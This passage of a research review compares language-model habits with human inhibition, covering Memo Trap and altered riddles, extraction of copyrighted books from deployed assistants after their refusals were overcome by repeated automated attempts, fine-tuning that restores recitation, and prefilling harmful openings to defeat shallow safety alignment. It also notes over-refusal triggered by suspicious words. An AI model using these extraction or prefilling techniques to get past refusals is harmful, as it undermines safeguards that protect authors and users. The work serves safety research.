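Small models can score higher on these tasks without having more control, because a model that has never memorised the proverb has no habit to override and can score about 50% on Memo Trap by guessing. As models grow, the familiar ending becomes more probable, but they may also get better at using the instruction. Accuracy falls while the habit strengthens faster than the use of instructions improves, and recovers if that reverses. The prize tasks have no neutral version like the one in Wang's experiment, so their scores alone cannot separate the two effects.

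### Larger models and longer training

Some of the declines reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling, including Redefine and Pattern Match Suppression. On six others, accuracy fell and then rose as model size increased, and on the remaining task it improved throughout.

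The table gives PaLM's accuracy in percent. In the last two columns, the prompt also contained one solved example, with either just the answer or both the answer and the reasoning.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, one example | 540 billion, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
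| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 52.2 |

Wei and colleagues counted Resisting Correction and Memo Trap among the reversals, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still did worse on both than the smallest. Performance recovered only partly, and on Memo Trap it did not reach chance.

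The reversals may occur because each task contains an easier one, such as reciting the proverb. Medium-sized models may be able to do only the easier task, while the largest can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

A single example helped the largest model a great deal on Memo Trap and Redefine. This suggests that part of the problem was understanding the task, not suppressing a response. On Pattern Match Suppression, the example alone had no effect, but reasoning raised accuracy from 0.2% to 52.2%. This gain is approximate because the researchers scored written answers in the reasoning condition and compared probabilities in the others. Reasoning also has to be within a model's ability. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Memo Trap fell to 4.5% when it had to write out its steps.

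Practice, like model size, can strengthen a habit. Stroop's students and Cohen and colleagues' network acquired their habits through practice, and the nearest equivalent in a language model is to keep pretraining a model of the same size. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) used existing saved versions of the eight Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They tested each model at eight points in its training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens.

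Accuracy on Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression fell during training, and it fell faster in the larger models. Accuracy on Resisting Correction generally rose with training and declined only in the largest model. Redefine showed no reliable trend overall, though accuracy seemed to fall in the two largest models. McKenzie and colleagues found that in Anthropic's larger base models, accuracy on Memo Trap and Redefine first rose during training and then fell. These models may have learned to use the instruction before they had memorised the familiar answers well enough to give them instead.

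This is good evidence that practice strengthens interference, and it isn't confounded by the many other differences between large and small models. But Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, and they tested only base models, which had not been trained to put an instruction ahead of a familiar phrase.

Models also make mistakes when code functions, physical constants or units are redefined. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), a line of Python swaps the names of two built-in functions, and larger models prefer the usual calls, which are now wrong. In *Pitfalls of Scale* (2025), Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues gave new values to physical constants and units of measurement. Larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the prompt or answer format affected the results but did not stop models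 from falling back on the memorised values.

### The prize tasks on reasoning models

Reasoning models can also deal with a habit by writing out what the instruction requires before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reran nine of the prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and varied how long the models reasoned. Scaling here means increasing the computation spent on an answer while keeping the model the same.

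Accuracy mostly stayed level or improved with more reasoning. All three models improved on Resisting Correction. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved, while o3 and o4-mini stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved on Pattern Match Suppression, where PaLM had scored almost zero. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4 on Memo Trap, where its accuracy fell when reasoning was switched on and then stayed at that level however long it reasoned. Longer reasoning helped o3 and o4-mini on that task.

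One drop in one model is weak evidence, but it does rule out the idea that reasoning always weakens a habit. Gema and colleagues also built new tasks on which longer reasoning reduced accuracy, mostly by including irrelevant material for models to reason about. The good results came from prize tasks that had been public since 2022, so later models may have been trained on them, and questions that no model has seen are a better test.

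### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote such questions for *The Riddle Riddle* by altering 30 riddles from the internet. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the only explanation needed is that Monday follows Sunday.

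Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, giving one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Another language model graded the answers, and a person who checked 240 of them largely agreed with its grades. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per riddle but instead accepted any that made logical sense. The stricter scoring led to the same conclusions. They also gave the questions to 100 adults, who each answered six on paper with no time limit.

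The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test. The models received the first 40% of each real riddle and had to continue it word for word.

| | Real riddles correct (%) | Altered riddles correct (%) | Riddles recited almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
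| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Average of the models | 84.9 | 50.7 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

When models got altered riddles wrong, 90.8% of the time they had answered as if the trick were still there. People did this in only 11.6% of their answers to altered riddles.

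The memory test measures the strength of the habit separately for each model and riddle. If a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were only 0.76 times as high. For a model with an even chance on the altered version, that is a drop from 50 to 43%. So stronger habits cause more errors, as the inhibition account predicts, but the effect is modest, as it was in Wang's experiment. Verbatim recall is a crude measure of cue strength, though, and a better one might show a larger effect.

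Gemini 3.1 Pro is a partial exception. It could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it answered 86.0% of the altered ones correctly, while Opus answered 34.6%. Adjusting statistically for differences between the riddles makes Gemini's drop in accuracy even smaller, from 97.8% on real riddles to 91.1% on altered ones. Two models can evidently have equally strong habits but differ greatly in how well they override them.

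The reason for the difference is unclear. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on their default settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score might be due to reasoning that the researchers could not see.

The comparison with people, though striking, is weak evidence about inhibition. The researchers left out the few answers from people who already knew a riddle, and the remaining participants solved only half of the original riddles, so most of them probably had no memorised answer to suppress. A fair comparison would need people who know the riddles by heart, and they might well make the same mistake of bringing up the horse.

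The models' errors also have a more charitable explanation. Questions that end in "How is this possible?" usually do have a trick, and a user who gets one detail of a famous riddle wrong has probably misremembered it. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be statistically rational, but reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed one. That is a fair criticism of the answers, but it leaves open whether the models failed to suppress a response or misjudged what the user wanted to know.

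### Altered puzzles with reasoning switched on

If these errors came only from answering too quickly, reasoning models should avoid them. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using 97 well-known puzzles made trivially easy by changing a few words.

One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and the proof takes some thought. The easy version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon.

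For 64 of the easy puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic but a different setting, such as football fans who switch teams. Like Wang's neutral words, these versions remove the familiar cue but keep the task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Famous puzzles (97) | Easy versions (97) | Easy versions (64) | Reworded easy versions (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
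| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 67 | 73 |
| GPT-4o (no extended reasoning) | 75.3 | 19.6 | 33 | 52 |

All the reasoning models lost accuracy on the easy versions, but much less than GPT-4o did. For about a fifth of the easy puzzles, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave wrong solutions that were almost identical to those for the original puzzles. So a model can reproduce a memorised solution even when it reasons step by step.

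Every model did better on the reworded versions, which suggests that the familiar wording caused some of the errors. It cannot be the only cause, because o1 still got 41% of these supposedly obvious questions wrong after rewording. The gain for o3 was 5 percentage points, or about three questions out of 64, which is too few to say much about that model alone.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *PHANTOM RECALL*, using 149 variations on 25 classic logic puzzles. Eleven models solved the originals almost perfectly but did far worse on the variations, often repeating the stock solution. Prompting the models to reason in a more structured way helped, but they still did worse on the variations than on the originals.

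These results may still overstate how often models get such questions right for the right reason. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, most models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. *BrainBench* (2026) reported average accuracy of 40% on questions of this kind and attributed the errors to a learned association between short distances and walking. But a model could also get them right by favouring the more cautious option. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each question with one in which the hidden constraint did not apply, and checked whether the model's decision changed. All ten models scored lower on this paired test than on ordinary accuracy, and prompts that had seemed to fix the problem lost most of their effect.

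The same objection applies to tests of refusal. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on a set of harmful requests, but this would not demonstrate control. The test therefore needs to pair each harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar.

### Habits that post-training creates

The habits so far come from pretraining or the prompt, but post-training creates habits too. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) consists of 1,012 instructions that go against what annotators usually reward, such as to give advice without lists or paragraph breaks, or to answer a simple question wrongly on purpose.

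Reasoning and size both helped. On the English questions, the largest Qwen3 model scored 54.2% in its reasoning version and 40.3% in its non-reasoning version. A smaller Qwen3 model scored 49.2% and 30.4%. The biggest gains came on tasks that asked for deliberately wrong answers, where reasoning raised the larger model's score from 21.9% to 58.4%. In the Question Correction category, however, its score fell from 34.8% to 5.9%. The two versions also had different post-training, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gains or the drop.

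This complicates the view that refusal is a weak new response holding back a strong old one. After enough safety training, refusing may itself become a habit that a suspicious word triggers, as when the o3 model refused one request for information about pyrotechnics and answered another.

### Why refusals may behave differently

The idea that larger models should be worse at overriding habits fits many base models from 2022 and 2023. It is not a general rule, because post-training, worked examples and reasoning can all improve models' use of instructions faster than the habit strengthens. The evidence better supports the prediction about cue strength. Longer pretraining made models worse on Memo Trap, better recall of a riddle was associated with more errors on its altered version, and removing a puzzle's familiar wording raised accuracy in every model that Malek and colleagues tested.

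The instructions in Memo Trap and Redefine, like Wang's definitions, specify what should replace the habitual response. A model that has to refuse a request usually lacks this help. However, developers train models directly on large numbers of harmful requests, whereas nobody set out to train the PaLM or Pythia models to resist famous quotations.

Refusal also differs from the prize tasks because it requires a model to go against what the user asked, whereas in those tasks the model overrides its habit to do what the user asked. Getting better at following instructions therefore won't necessarily help a model refuse. In *Prompt Injection*, another winning task in the contest, the prompt told models to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. Performance improved with model size at first, then got worse as larger models began to follow the embedded instructions.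 McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a better ability to follow instructions caused the decline.

As in Wang's experiment, the habitual answers were mostly harmless. A closer test would use text that a model has memorised but been trained not to recite, such as copyrighted books.

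## Refusals to recite memorised books

Memo Trap tested models on single phrases that they had memorised. Some models have also memorised whole novels, and after a few lines of one, they assign almost all the probability to the author's next word. Companies try to stop their assistants from reciting copyrighted books, so when a user asks an assistant to continue a famous novel word for word, it has to refuse despite one of the strongest cues that text can provide.

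### Measuring what a model has memorised

A model has memorised a passage if its weights, the numbers set during training, store enough of the passage for the model to reproduce it. Researchers usually test this by giving the model 50 tokens from a book, about 38 words, and calculating the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the 50 tokens' individual probabilities, so even if each token has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of only about 0.5%.

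Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They checked this threshold on a novel that came out after the models' training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most predictable of its roughly 62,000 passages had a probability of about 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is about 30 nats below the threshold.

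In tests of 14 open models on 200 books, most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But for Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta, passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 90.9% of the first Harry Potter novel, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous book. Given only the opening words, the model generated almost the entire Harry Potter book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. For Llama 1 65B, an older model of about the same size, such passages covered only 25.5% of the Harry Potter book, so size alone does not determine how much a model memorises.

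Exact matching misses passages that differ from the book by a comma or a space. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of the exact text and close variants, allowing up to five token edits. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model gave the exact text a probability of 14%, but including variants raised the total to at least 72%. In the Llama 2 family, the number of memorised passages from the novel rose from 240 with 7 billion parameters to 535 with 13 billion and 4,324 with 70 billion. In the largest model, 1,606 of these counted only when variants were included. Measuring exact text alone would therefore underestimate memorisation most in large models.

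The cue strength in the formula for reward training compares complying with refusing, so these probabilities don't quite measure it. A model can comply with a request to continue a book it doesn't know by making something up. Memorisation makes the exact text far more probable, but we can't infer from that how much it raises the base model's preference for complying over refusing.

### Four deployed models

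In 2023, researchers got an early version of ChatGPT to emit passages of its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial assistants would recite books. Ahmed and colleagues ran their experiments in August and September 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They used thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States, and chose most of the thirteen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them.

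The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. The companies that run these models don't let outsiders see the probabilities for a given text, so the researchers compared the output with the book. Their measure, *near-verbatim recall*, is the share of the book's words that the model reproduces in long, almost exact passages. A program finds runs of matching words, joins runs separated by only a few differing words, and discards any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. This method misses some real recitation but should rarely count a coincidental match.

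Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without refusing and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel, respectively. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers overcame the refusals with repeated automated attempts. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the book. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%, about 3,200 words, and refused again at the end of the first chapter. In most runs with other books, the models reproduced 10% or less of the text. None of them managed to continue the opening of a control novel published on 31 July 2025.

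Once Claude's refusal failed, the memorised text ran on to the end of the book, as one would expect if a refusal holds back a strong habit. GPT-4.1's result shows that this doesn't always happen. The difference can't be attributed to memorisation, because the companies trained their models differently and the researchers adjusted the settings for each model to get as much text as possible. Some services also have filters separate from the model. Gemini's sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, which is not a refusal by the model. Ahmed and colleagues warn against using their figures to compare models.

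Low recall doesn't show that a refusal worked. When asked to continue *Beloved*, Claude complied and wrote more than 100,000 words, but most of them weren't from the novel, and they reproduced only 2.0% of it.

### Different books, same model

Comparing books within one model avoids the differences between companies. The table covers the two models that refused at first. It gives the number of attempts before each model's best match to the book's opening, and Claude's recall of the whole book.

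| Book | Attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude's recall (%) | Attempts with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* (public domain) | 6 | 97.5 | 5 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 258 | 95.8 | 5,179 |
| *1984* | 6 | 95.5 | 183 |
| *Frankenstein* (public domain) | 43 | 94.3 | 24 |
| *The Hobbit* | 23 | 70.2 | 24 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 6 | 35.6 | 1,405 |
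| *The Hunger Games* | 23 | 32.6 | 9,949 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 6 | 10.1 | 213 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 6 | 5.6 | 7,842 |
| *Beloved* | 6 | 2.0 | 42 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 2,143 | 0.8 | no success |
| *Catch-22* | 23 | 0.1 | no success |

Across all twelve books, the rank correlation between Claude's recall of a book and the number of attempts needed to get past its refusals is close to zero, which is evidence against the idea that memorisation weakens refusals. For example, *1984* and *Beloved* both took six attempts, although Claude's recall was 95.5% for *1984* and 2.0% for *Beloved*.

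This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the number of attempts is a poor measure of how firmly a model refuses. An attempt succeeded only if the model produced roughly the right text, so the failures include wrong continuations as well as refusals. Six of the books took exactly 6 attempts with Claude and three took 23, which suggests that the same few attempts succeeded regardless of the book. The attempts also tested only a book's first lines, whereas recall is measured over the whole book. The opening lines of *1984* and *Beloved* are both widely quoted, so the cue may have been equally strong for both when Claude had to refuse.

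The point at which GPT-4.1 refused again is more suggestive. Whenever the researchers got text from the model in their main experiments, the text came from the first chapter, and the model then refused to continue. Recall of a memorised book may be weaker at the end of a chapter. When Llama 3.1 70B recited Harry Potter, it tended to end the text there, and Cooper and colleagues had to add the next chapter heading to keep it going. GPT-4.1's refusal may therefore have returned where its tendency to continue the book was weakest, as the prediction about cue strength implies. But the end of a chapter is also a natural place for an assistant to end an answer, and nobody measured GPT-4.1's probabilities at that point.

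GPT-4.1 had memorised more than the first chapters. It sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one, and Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter and allowed retries.

### Recall after fine-tuning

If post-training only suppresses recitation, a small amount of further training should bring it back, much as Stroop's students soon recovered their old reading habit.

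Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write passages of fiction and non-fiction from summaries. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the longest exact passages exceeded 460 words. Training only on novels by Haruki Murakami led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. The models must therefore have learned these books before fine-tuning.

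The paper's claim that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books is much less secure. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects to how Liu and colleagues calculated this figure. Liu and colleagues generated 100 answers for each excerpt and counted every match of five or more words anywhere in the book. The summaries also contained names, events and phrases from the excerpts, which a capable model could use to rebuild short stretches of the original. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the reported coverage was between 20 and 51%, although no single answer matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. Cooper, who also worked on the study of the four deployed models, accepts that the long passages are genuine.

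Other evidence supports the objection to short matches. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages that were not in it. The model correctly continued the passages outside its training data for ten tokens about 24% as often as those in it. In Liu and colleagues' breakdown, 77% of the covered words in books by authors outside the fine-tuning data came from matches of five to nine words. For some books, though, recall was extensive even when only long matches were counted. In GPT-4o's output, exact passages of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

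Llama 3.1 405B gives the most useful result for the comparison with inhibition, because Meta released both the base model and the instruction-tuned version. Coverage reached 92.0% in the base model, with passages of up to 2,680 words. It was 10.5 to 24.5% after instruction tuning, but rose to 49.7 to 80.3% when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Murakami. Cooper's objection applies to these figures too, so the size of the recovery is uncertain, but instruction tuning evidently left much of the memorised text in place.

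That result supports the prediction that pretrained behaviour returns easily, but it is weaker evidence about refusals. In the tests before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote a new passage that followed the summary, as an assistant normally would, rather than refusing. The fine-tuning therefore reversed a change in how the model wrote, which need not have come from safety training.

The choice of fine-tuning text also mattered. Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, but computer-generated stories restored much less recitation. After training on those stories, GPT-4o's longest exact passage from *The Handmaid's Tale* stayed at 18 words, although the other two models produced passages of 64 and 90 words. The difference between novels and generated stories fits the selection view better, since training on real novels could make the model write more like a published novelist and less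 like an assistant. If fine-tuning merely removed a block on recitation, training on any kind of story should have worked about equally well.

### A test within one model

No one has yet published a measurement of how often a single model refuses to recite a passage depending on how well it has memorised it. Such a study would need an open model with both a base version and an assistant version that refuses at least some requests to recite. Llama 3.1 would be a candidate if its assistant version refuses often enough.

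Comparing famous books with obscure ones would not be enough. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and its average coverage, so more famous books tend to be more memorised. But a model may also identify a famous book as copyrighted more easily, which would strengthen the refusal along with the cue.

Comparing passages from the same book avoids most of this problem, because the author, title and legal status stay the same. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but it can't reproduce some long stretches even when the prompt includes the preceding 800 tokens. Researchers would first measure, in the base model, how probable each passage is and how strongly the prompt favours complying over refusing. They would then ask the assistant plainly for each passage many times, and record refusals separately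 from wrong continuations. As controls, they would use passages from books published after training, to show how often the assistant refuses when it has nothing to recite, and memorised books in the public domain, to show whether it refuses when it has no legal reason to.

A stricter version would choose at random which passages a model memorises. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on data with inserted book passages and measured how well the models had memorised them. Giving such models identical refusal training would separate the effect of memorisation on refusal from the effect of fame.

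If the log-odds of refusing fall by about 1 nat for each nat by which the base model favours complying, the result would match the formula for reward training. A fall of about 0.1 nats would match Wang's experiment with redefined words.

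## Stopping after an answer has begun

GPT-4.1 recited the first chapter of a Harry Potter novel and then refused to go on, stopping a response that was already under way. Psychologists use the stop-signal task to study the ability to stop a response that has already begun, and their main theory of the task makes exact predictions about timing.

### A race between going and stopping

In the usual version of the task, people press the left or right key to match an arrow, but on some trials a signal not to press follows soon after the arrow. When someone stops successfully, there is no key press to time, so researchers can't directly observe how long stopping takes.

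In 1984, Gordon Logan and William Cowan found a way to calculate it. Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan (2018), in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, set out their model. The arrow starts a go process, the signal starts a stop process, and whichever finishes first determines what happens. A response escapes when

go time < signal delay + stopping time

Suppose a person's go times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, and stopping always takes 220 milliseconds. If the signal comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow, the stop process finishes at 470 milliseconds. About 38% of go processes finish before then, and in those cases the person responds despite the signal. If the signal comes at 350 milliseconds, this happens about 76% of the time.

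| Signal delay (ms) | Stop process finishes (ms) | Responses that escape | Average time of escaped responses (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 370 | 10% | 323 |
| 250 | 470 | 38% | 400 |
| 350 | 570 | 76% | 459 |
| 450 | 670 | 96% | 490 |

Researchers run this calculation backwards to work out the stopping time from the person's go times and the share of responses they failed to stop at each delay. In healthy young adults, the stopping time is usually between 200 and 250 milliseconds.

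A high failure rate does not necessarily mean that someone is bad at stopping. If the person in the example slowed their responses to an average of 600 milliseconds, they would fail to stop only 10% of the time at a delay of 250 milliseconds, even with the same stopping time. Joseph Lappin and Charles Eriksen observed in 1966 that people slow down like this. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019), which more than 40 researchers agreed on, therefore recommends telling people not to wait for the signal and giving it on only 25% of trials. It also recommends lengthening the delay after each successful stop and shortening it after each failure, so that people fail about half the time.

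In the model, the go process runs just as it would without a signal. Escaped responses should then be faster than ordinary ones, as in the last column of the table, because only the fast ones finish before the stop process. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* checked this in 8,464 participants in a large study of adolescent brain development. Escaped responses took 456 milliseconds on average and ordinary ones took 543. But in 6.2% of participants the escaped responses were slower, which is inconsistent with the model.

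*Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (Bissett, Jones and colleagues, 2021) found serious departures from the independence assumption at short delays, for both fast and slow responses and both hand and eye movements. Researchers still disagree about how common these departures are. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* mentions a later study that found none, and suggests that task complexity may matter.

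The departures can change a conclusion. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* reports that Bissett and colleagues at first found that people stopped faster when signals occurred on 40% of trials than when they occurred on 20%. But the difference was 16 milliseconds among people whose average signal delay was below 300 milliseconds, where the model is least trustworthy, and only 4 milliseconds, which was not a reliable difference, among the others. The prediction that refusals should fail more often when they have been rare is based on this kind of result.

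Bissett and colleagues found the worst departures from the simple race in selective stopping, where people have to stop for one signal and ignore another. Refusing is more like this version of the task, because a language model has to refuse some requests and answer others that look similar.

### What the race and the formula predict

In a language model, the number of tokens written so far could correspond to elapsed time. If so, refusals should work at the start of an answer and fail more often once a harmful answer is under way. The comparison is loose because the harmful request is present before the model writes anything. In the laboratory, that would be a stop signal with no delay, which people nearly always obey.

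The formula for reward training predicts the same failures, because a harmful opening strengthens the base model's preference for carrying on. Apply it only to answers that share a particular harmful opening, and it gives

log-odds of breaking off = base model's log-odds of breaking off at that point + (reward for breaking off − reward for carrying on)/β

If breaking off a harmful answer earns a much higher reward than completing it, perfect training adds a bonus for stopping at every point in the answer, not just at the first token.

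When a model fails to stop, as when it complies with a disguised request, it may have failed to override a strong habit because the base model's preference outweighed the bonus. Training may also never have added the bonus at that point, which would be a different kind of failure.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that safety training had mainly changed how answers begin. They gave 330 harmful requests to two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and their chat versions. The chat versions nearly always refused in the same few words. The Llama chat version began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

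The researchers then made the base models start their answers with similar words. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model and opening | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no set opening | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| Base model, "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| Base model, "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Base model, "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
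| Chat version, no set opening | 0 | 2.1 |

Starting a base model's response with a five-word refusal made the model about as safe as one with safety training. In ordinary writing, people who start by declining rarely go on to help, and base models learn this pattern from their training text. Safety training can therefore produce a whole refusal by making its first few words more probable.

Qi and colleagues found signs that safety fine-tuning mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. They took harmful answers that another model had written and measured, token by token, how far each chat model's predictions differed from its base model's. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, a pattern they call *shallow safety alignment*.

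We can't determine from this measurement alone why a model fails to stop. If the base model favours carrying on by 20 nats and training adds a 6-nat bonus for stopping, the chat model still favours carrying on by 14. The two models' predictions would be almost identical, even though the full bonus applied.

In a more helpful experiment, they supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. They also tested a version trained further on 256 harmful requests, half the time to refuse at once and half the time to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

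| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| After recovery training | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

As predicted, the original model usually failed to stop once a harmful answer had begun. The failure rate rose mostly within the first five tokens and then levelled off below 60%, whereas in the race model nearly every response escapes inhibition if the stop signal comes late enough. The rate may have levelled off only because the model was not always able or inclined to produce a harmful answer, since even its base model did so for just 68.6% of the requests.

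The second row suggests that the original model failed mainly because its training had not covered this situation. If the tendency to continue a started answer had been too strong to overcome, 256 examples would hardly have been enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, because direct training on examples can change a model's behavior more strongly than the original training did. The extra training made the model only slightly less helpful. On a standard test, its answers beat an older model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

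### Why training stays near the beginning

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to be rewarded for abandoning one.

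In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason why most of the learning in refusal training happens at the start of the refusal. *Autoregressive consistency* is their term for a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. Training raises the score of the correct next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, this factor is 0.95. A few words later, when the text is plainly a refusal, the model may give the next word a probability of 99%, which reduces the factor to 0.01.

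Their theorem assumes that, after some point in every training answer, the base model gives each next token a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. It also assumes that the training steps are small enough and that predictions change smoothly with the model's weights. Under these assumptions, it guarantees that fine-tuning on refusals or training with DPO leaves the predictions after that point close to the base model's.

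The measurements support this assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. The proof limits the sensitivity of later predictions by a factor of √(2ε). When ε is 0.5, this factor is 1, which adds no constraint because the quantity it limits can never exceed 1. An average of 0.5 may still combine many near-certain tokens with a few uncertain ones, and the argument would hold for the near-certain tokens. Lyu and colleagues claim only a weaker version of the assumption.

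The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning, so the explanation there has to come from Qi and colleagues. Also, even if the later words of a refusal produced a strong training signal, they could only teach a model how to continue refusing, not how to abandon a harmful answer.

### Turning a refusal around

If a model tends to continue whatever it has started, harmful text should have the same effect anywhere in an answer. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting the beginning of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it then continued with a harmful answer more than 75% of the time.

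They also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training and tested it with harmful text at the start of the answer and inside a refusal. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Further training | 25 tokens at the start | 100 tokens at the start | 25 tokens inside a refusal | 100 tokens inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
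| Recovery from harmful text inside refusals | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

In the first row, whether the model had already been refusing made no measurable difference. This has no counterpart in the race model, in which the trial ends once the stop process wins. A language model selects a new token at every step, so it can stop refusing after it has begun.

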